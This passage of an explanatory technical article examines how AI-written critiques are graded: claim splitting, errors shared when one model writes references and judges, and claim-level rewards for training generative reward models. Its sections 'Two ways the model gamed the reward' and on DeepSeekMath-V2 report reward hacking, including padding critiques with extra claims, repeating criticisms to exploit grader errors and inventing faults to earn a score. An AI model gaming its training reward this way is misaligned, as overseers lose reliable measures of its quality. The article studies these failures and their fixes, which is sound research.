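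Splitting helped in some cases and hurt considerably in others. For MiniCheck on the Wikipedia statements, the FActScore prompt reduced a + b − 1 from 0.60 to 0.42. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off in which smaller claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim adds another chance of a splitting or evidence error. A weak checker gains more from the easier claims than a strong one does.

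They then varied the number of claims directly by having GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a set number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 of the verdicts fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then returned to 0.62 with nine. A critique of a few sentences is closer to the middle of that range of lengths, where moderate splitting helped.

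In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) trained a small splitting model using three automatic measures of a claim list's quality. Completeness is the probability that the whole list supports the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that follow from that text. Semantic entropy falls when claims overlap. Four distinct claims have an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms, but 1.04 if two of them mean the same thing.

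Good marks on these measures did not lead to better fact-checking. All seven checkers that Huang tested were less accurate after the new model had split the text into claims, by between 0.1 and 6.6 percentage points. With GPT-4's lists of claims, taken from *MiniCheck* (2024), three checkers improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Huang blames the rule that one unsupported claim fails the whole text. This is plausible, because if a checker passes each true claim 95% of the time, independently, a fully true text with four claims passes only 81% of the time.

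Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) give evidence about splitting too little in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. They tested DyDecomp, the method from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, which learns when to split and produced an average of only 1.7 claims per text. On answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, it accepted 94% of the supported texts and rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones, so a + b − 1 was about 0.02. A grader with those rates for the claims in a critique would report a precision between 0.92 and 0.94 for any critic, good or bad. Magomere and colleagues' own method split the same texts into about 31 claims each. It accepted 61% of the supported texts and rejected 50% of the unsupported ones, which is more balanced but still weak.

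Their error analysis suggests one reason. The checker tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. The analysis gives examples without counts, so it doesn't show how often this happened. Other errors were unrelated to splitting, such as those involving outdated evidence or debatable labels. In critique grading, merging a true remark with a false one could have a similar effect. The rice example assumes the grading model rejects the merged claim, but a lenient model might accept it because half of it is true.

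People who inspect the lists usually find fewer problems than these swings in accuracy suggest. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 lists by hand and found faults in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a claim partly unsplit, two had unresolved references and one contained an uninformative claim. It found no invented or missing claims. Correcting the faulty lists changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120.

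*Factcheck-Bench* (2023), which used an older model, found more disagreement. ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those. In Magomere and colleagues' study, three of the researchers rated splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. The lists of claims from the FActScore prompt were usually complete but almost always contained repetition, and some claims were as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

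None of these studies tested critiques, and some of their results apply to critiques better than others. A fact-checker usually searches for evidence for each claim, so more claims mean more failed searches. MetaCritique avoids this source of noise by giving the grading model the same reference answer for every claim. Fact-checking also tends to end in one verdict for the whole text, which a single wrong label can reverse. In a critique with eight claims, one wrong label changes the precision by only an eighth.

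The same splitting errors probably occur in critiques, and some may be worse there. If the list of claims leaves out the word "because", most biographies lose little, but a criticism could lose its main point. The low error rate in *VetScore* is therefore encouraging for critiques, but it isn't an estimate of their error rate.

### When one model does everything

MetaCritique uses the same model to write the references, split the critiques and judge the claims. Suppose the question is which desert is the world's largest, and the answer being critiqued is the Sahara. The correct answer is Antarctica, which counts as a desert because it gets so little rain or snow. A grading model that makes the same mistake will write a wrong reference answer, and its reference critique will contain only the claim that the Sahara is correct.

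One critic writes, "The answer is wrong. The largest desert is Antarctica." The grading model labels both claims false and finds that the critique misses the one reference claim, so precision and recall are both 0. Another critic writes, "The answer is correct," and gets 1.00 on both. A single factual error has reversed the ranking, and the scores don't reveal it because the references and the labels both contain it.

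Most cases are less extreme, but a milder form can still favour the wrong critic. Suppose critic X has a true precision of 0.80 and critic Y one of 0.70. The grading model passes 88% of true claims from either of them. It rejects 88% of X's false claims but only 40% of Y's, because Y tends to make the same mistakes as the grading model. The observed scores are

X: 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 ≈ 0.73

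Y: 0.88 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.80

Y now appears to be the better critic. Grading another thousand critiques would make this wrong ranking look more certain, because averaging reduces random errors but not errors that always favour the same critic.

Adding more judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of the average of m judges has variance

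σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges' scores reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 29%. Five judges with independent errors would reduce it by 55%. Judges from different developers may have fewer errors in common than copies of one model, but they were trained on much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

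There is little direct evidence of this effect in critique grading, but Gusev's study of peer review offers a hint. GPT-6 Luna extracted the problems in each review and linked those that matched across reviews of the same paper. Gusev compared these links with the majority vote of three other models. Luna found 84.2% of the majority's links for papers with at least two reviews that a detector had flagged as machine-written, but 72.5% for papers with no flagged reviews. Models may be better at matching points that a model wrote.

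However, the two groups of papers could differ in other ways. Within the papers that had flagged reviews, Luna found about as many links between two unflagged reviews as the majority did, but that comparison uses only 70 links. Gusev also notes that all the judges were language models, so the check can't rule out errors they share.

*DecMetrics* shows how the same problem can affect a measure of splitting quality. Huang trained the classifier behind the three measures on lists of claims from the model Qwen3-32B. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on test data from the same source, but only 72.0% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where three ordinary models scored 92–94%. Qwen3-32B scored much higher on completeness and correctness than two other general-purpose models, but the benchmark included data built from its lists. It was also the largest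 of the three, so some of its lead may be real. Huang also used the measures as the reward when training a splitting model, so that model's high scores on them are weak evidence that its lists are good.

People can break the circularity by doing any stage themselves, such as writing the reference answer, but in MetaCritique's main test they supplied only the labels.

### Ways to check the grading model

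The verbatim quotes that Gusev and Li and colleagues require are the easiest check to run, because a program can search the critique for them. Several claims with the same quote may indicate over-splitting. But a claim can misstate the text it quotes. For example, the splitting model could correctly quote "does not give the amount for one person" and still write that the answer gives that amount. The quotes help find missed claims only if someone reads the parts of the critique that no claim quotes.

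Wanner and colleagues recommend a stricter filter that removes every claim the original sentence doesn't support. This raised the average scores of the six prompts from 33.0–35.3% to 35.6–38.0%, because the claims that the splitting model had invented or distorted were usually false. The gap between the highest and lowest prompts hardly changed. The filter helps with invented and reversed claims, but not with missing claims or uneven splitting, and it relies on a model to determine what the sentence supports.

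Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in each list of claims and rewrite the list. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with lists from the FActScore prompt, and from 67.3% to 68.3% with the better lists from the VeriScore prompt. Correcting the lists therefore seems to help most when the splitting is poor. The corrected FActScore lists were only slightly better than not splitting at all, which gave 65.3%.

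Comparing a model's list of claims with a human's can reveal claims the model missed. Luna missed very few in Gusev's audit. Quotes from its claims matched 94.2% of 168 passages that experts had marked as weaknesses in 60 NeurIPS reviews, close to the 96.7% for the Nature-family reviews.

The test for a match was loose, though. A quote only had to share five consecutive words with the human passage, or all the words of the shorter one if either had fewer than five. A list that merged two neighbouring criticisms would still match both, and so would one with the right quotes and the wrong paraphrases. The audit is therefore good evidence that Luna missed few claims, but much weaker evidence about the other errors. The NeurIPS experts also marked only weaknesses tied to a specific claim in the paper, so that sample can't be used to measure how many of Luna's claims were spurious.

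To test whether the list depends on the choice of model, Gusev ran three other models on 2,106 reviews and compared the words each one quoted. The average F1 was 78.5% between Luna's quotes and those of another model, and 80.5% between pairs of the other three. This measure ignores how finely each model splits a passage, so it shows agreement on where the criticism is but not on how many claims it contains.

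Running the whole process with each model is more informative. On the same 510 papers, the average share of problems that two reviews had in common ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, depending on the model. With all four models, the average share at ICLR rose between 2026 and 2027, by 7.0 to 9.6 percentage points. For a single paper, the results from two models differed by 5.5 points on average, which is large compared with the averages. A second extractor therefore supports the comparison between years much better than any one paper's score. The agreement could still come from errors that all four models share.

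Of these checks, only a sample that people have split and labelled can catch such errors, and it also provides the values of a and b. It works best if the labellers split the critiques before seeing the model's lists, since people who start from a list seldom add to it.

If b is about 0.88, the sample must contain about 41 false claims to estimate it to within 0.10 with 95% confidence. At the rates of false claims in Sun and colleagues' test set, that means labelling about 150 claims from model-written critiques or 330 from human-written ones. The labellers would also need a sample that size from each critic in the comparison, because a grader that rejects most of one critic's false claims may accept most of another's.

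## What happens when the scores are used to train models

A generative reward model critiques two answers and picks the better one, and developers use its verdicts to train other models. They usually train the reward model itself by reinforcement learning. It writes several critiques of the same two answers, each critique gets a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with a human's preference and 0 if it doesn't.

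With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model can tell which answer is better for 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40%. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. These guesses get the full reward, so training also reinforces the bad reasons given for them.

Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from RM-R1, a small open reward model. They found hardly any such cases in mathematics, where a bad method rarely leads to the right answer.

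Here "flawed" means only that a critique matched a human's poorly, so some of these critiques may have been sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the comparisons, which means it graded its own critiques.

### RM-NLHF's bonus for matching a human's reasons

RM-NLHF rewards a correct verdict and adds a bonus to that reward when GPT-5 mini scores the match between the critique's core claims and those in a human's critique at an F1 above 0.5.

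| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a user wants a plan for a day in Lisbon with a toddler, and a human prefers plan A because it leaves time for a nap, its sights are close together, and plan B's restaurant opens too late. One model critique picks A for the nap, the short distances and the friendly tone. Two claims match, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67, and the critique gets the bonus. Another critique picks A for the nap, the tone and the layout. Only one claim matches, so its F1 is 0.33 and it gets only the 1 for its verdict.

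In general, a critique earns the bonus if the number of matches is more than a quarter of all the core claims in the two critiques combined. The threshold makes small grading errors harmless for most critiques, but a critique that scores just above 0.5 earns as much as a perfect one.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the answers and the critique. They kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. In an early test, they gave the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and rewarded just the verdict on the others. This worked worse than giving no bonus.

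The paper compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus to the same model trained without it. Accuracy was higher with the bonus on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, but the seven scores it lists with the bonus average only 63.4%, so the average gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

The critiques also became more useful. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers under instructions to make only the changes a critique recommended. In both conditions, RM-NLHF chose the two answers to be critiqued, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critiques fairly well. Revisions based on RM-NLHF's critiques solved 87.2% of the coding problems in HumanEval+, against 82.3% for critiques from the model trained on verdicts alone, a difference of 8 problems out of 164. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500,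 the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%.

Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a question-answering model. Answers from the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four judge models. These answers were also shorter, so the judges were not simply favoring longer answers.

### Two ways the model gamed the reward

Wang and colleagues first tried recall as the measure of agreement, and the reward model learned to write far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

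Unmatched claims don't lower recall, so a critic rewarded only for recall has reason to add any claim with even a small chance of matching. Suppose a human gives three reasons for preferring plan A. A critic who gives twelve reasons, including all three of the human's, has a recall of 1.00. A critic who gives three reasons, two of which match, has a recall of 0.67, though most readers would find that critique more useful.

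Replacing recall with F1 reverses that ranking, because the critic with twelve reasons now scores 2 × 3 / (12 + 3), or 0.40, and the other still scores 0.67. But F1 doesn't completely remove the incentive to add unlikely claims. Adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, a claim with a 25% chance of matching is still worth adding, even though the human probably didn't make it.

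The second failure appeared after long training with F1 and MetaRM. The model repeated the same criticisms, and its outputs became extremely long. The critique reward rose unreasonably while verdicts became less accurate.

F1 doesn't reward repetition if the grading model counts correctly. Suppose humans give three reasons, and a critic repeats one of them, that plan A leaves time for a nap, three times. If the grading model treats the copies as one claim, F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.50. If it treats them as three claims and lets only one match, F1 falls to 0.33. But if it mistakenly matches each copy to a different human reason, F1 is 1.00. The reward model must therefore have exploited errors in the grading, in MetaRM's predictions, or in both. Wang and colleagues don't separate the two. MetaRM is an obvious possible source, because it predicts a reward directly from the text without counting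 matches.

Training can favour a less accurate model if it is much better at earning the bonus, even though only correct verdicts can earn it. The average reward for validly formatted outputs is p(1 + λs), where p is the share of verdicts that are correct and s is the share of correct verdicts that earn the bonus. If λ is 0.5, a model with p = 0.80 and s = 0.50 averages 1.00, while a model with p = 0.75 and s = 0.90 averages 1.09.

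The fix was the rule mentioned earlier, under which the grading model now gives a repetitive critique an F1 of 0 before counting anything. Such a critique loses the bonus but can still earn the reward for its verdict. The rule also takes the bonus from a good critique that restates its main point, and it covers only the form of gaming that Wang and colleagues had noticed. In both failures, the score went up as the critiques got worse, which is strong evidence that training can increase agreement with a human critique without improving critique quality.

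### RC-GRPO: reasons in order of importance

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a stricter reward. They are a different group from the developers of RM-NLHF. Li and colleagues call the method RC-GRPO, from "rationale consistency" and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization.

GPT-5 first splits each human critique into atomic reasons and drops generic remarks and repetition. The reward model writes its own reasons as a list, with the most important first. A Qwen model then matches the two lists one to one. The reward for the reasons is average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

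AP = Σ P(k) I(k) / h

Here h is the number of human reasons, I(k) is 1 if the model's kth reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that have matches. Suppose the human gives three reasons and the model gives five, two of which match. If the matches are the model's first and second reasons, AP is (1/1 + 2/2)/3, or 0.67. If they are its fourth and fifth, AP is (1/4 + 2/5)/3, or 0.22. Recall is 0.67 in both cases.

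As with recall, an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower average precision, and training, unlike the evaluation, doesn't limit the number of reasons. A model can therefore still raise its score by padding the list with extra reasons, though by less than under recall, because a late match adds less than an early one.

The final reward is AP if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore earns 0, whereas it would earn 1 under RM-NLHF. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

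The table shows how training changed rationale consistency, the average share of human reasons that a model recovers, with partial credit for partial matches.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Rewarding only verdicts made the model's reasons less like a human's. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%.

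Consistency improved much more on HelpSteer3, which supplied the training critiques, than on creative writing. Some of the gain probably came from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. The accuracy gains on JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct, are harder to explain that way. Using the combined reward instead of verdict rewards raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a larger one. The training procedures differed only in the reward.

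### EnGRICH: generated keypoints

RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every training pair. EnGRICH instead trains a model to write the keypoints that a good critique should cover. Li and colleagues started with 12,000 pairs that had human critiques and 48,000 that had only preferences.

A large Qwen model turned the human critiques into keypoints. A smaller model, the keypoint writer, learned to produce similar lists from the question and the two answers alone. Another model, the checker, learned to label each keypoint as correctly stated, missing or misstated in a critique. During training, the reward model writes eight critiques of each pair, and the checker compares them with one generated list. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 + 0.5q, where q is the keypoint F1 described earlier. The reward has no threshold, so it increases with each extra keypoint a critique gets right.

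If all eight verdicts are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. The model then revises one critique using the keypoints and their labels, without being told which answer is better. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original critique.

The keypoint writer is also trained. Its reward is higher when its keypoints give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. Where a human critique exists, the reward also depends on whether the writer's keypoints rank equally correct critiques as the human's keypoints would. For the other 80% of pairs, the reward depends only on verdicts, so the writer could learn to produce keypoints that favour the winning answer without identifying why it is better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking.

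One experiment tested the claim-level reward by setting its weight to zero and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives CC-F1, which measures overall agreement with a human critique, and inconsistency, the share of correct verdicts whose critiques count as flawed under RM-NLHF's test.

| Base model | Measure | With claim-level reward | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | CC-F1 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
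| Gemma 3 12B | Inconsistency | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | CC-F1 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Inconsistency | 28.1% | 34.2% |

The improvement appears on both measures and both base models. Extra length doesn't seem to explain it, because EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other methods.

Agreement with human critiques is still low in absolute terms, with a CC-F1 of 19.4, even though an inconsistency of 17.1% implies that about 83% of correct verdicts had adequate critiques. The inconsistency test counts only decisive arguments, and sometimes only one, while CC-F1 counts every claim the model makes, including vague praise. A critique can therefore include the main reason and still share few points with the human's. CC-F1 also covers a narrower set of examples, so the two figures describe slightly different critiques.

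Li and colleagues also had two other models revise answers using critiques from each method. On mathematics, coding and general questions, EnGRICH's critiques improved answers more than those of the three other methods tested. But each reward model first chose which two of eight candidate answers to critique. Some of the improvement may come from better choices of answers, so the earlier RM-NLHF revision test is clearer evidence about the critiques themselves.

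### The same methods under one group's training

Li and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same two base models. This table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH without claim-level reward | 66.9 | 68.2 |
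| EnGRICH with a fixed keypoint writer | 66.2 | 66.7 |

RM-NLHF lost almost all of its advantage over the verdict reward here, and on Gemma it did slightly worse. RC-GRPO did no better, but it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict reward used all 60,000. Li and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than its competitors, so these results don't refute the original ones. But the results suggest that a claim-level reward won't improve verdicts in every setup.

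Within EnGRICH, adding the claim-level reward raised the result by about two points, which is the most direct evidence in the table that the reward helps. In the last row, where the keypoint writer was fixed after its initial training, CC-F1 on Gemma was 16.4, compared with 15.0 without the claim-level reward, but accuracy was 1.5 points lower and slightly below that of ordinary verdict training. A model can therefore agree more closely with human critiques but give worse verdicts if the keypoints suit the new data poorly.

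Reward models trained with EnGRICH were also better for training other models. One model started at 84.8% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Its score rose to 87.1% when trained with an EnGRICH reward model and fell to 83.7% with one trained on verdicts alone. A program can check whether answers follow those instructions, so the gain doesn't depend on another model's rating of the answers.

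### Checking whether the faults are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced a similar problem with a model that checks mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They first rewarded the verifier for how close its score was to an expert's, so it could get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults.

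Their remedy was meta-verification, a second check on whether the named faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It gives 0 if every named fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis has wording errors or a score that doesn't fit its faults. The verifier's reward is

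R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 for a valid format, R_score is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

This resembles a coarse version of factual precision, while RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO measure agreement. A verifier that finds a real gap no expert mentioned can earn full credit, because there is no reference critique to match. Repeating a real fault doesn't add to the reward. The approach suits proofs because a step is usually either justified or not. It would be harder to use on a claim such as "plan A has a friendlier tone".

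The meta-verifier doesn't check for missed faults. Under its prompt, it must accept even an analysis that finds no errors in an obviously wrong proof. R_score partly compensates, since a verifier that calls a fatally flawed proof complete earns 0. But if a proof has three fatal flaws, a verifier that names only one and scores the proof 0 can still earn the full reward, and a writer who repaired only that flaw would still have a broken proof.

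Adding meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Given the RM-NLHF exploits, a rise in the score used for training is, by itself, weak evidence that the analyses improved.

Shao and colleagues offer some outside support. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and a majority of meta-verification checks had to confirm any faults it reported. In their quality checks, the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment. The final system also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. That result depends on the whole training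 process and on heavy computing at test time, so it can't show how much meta-verification contributed.
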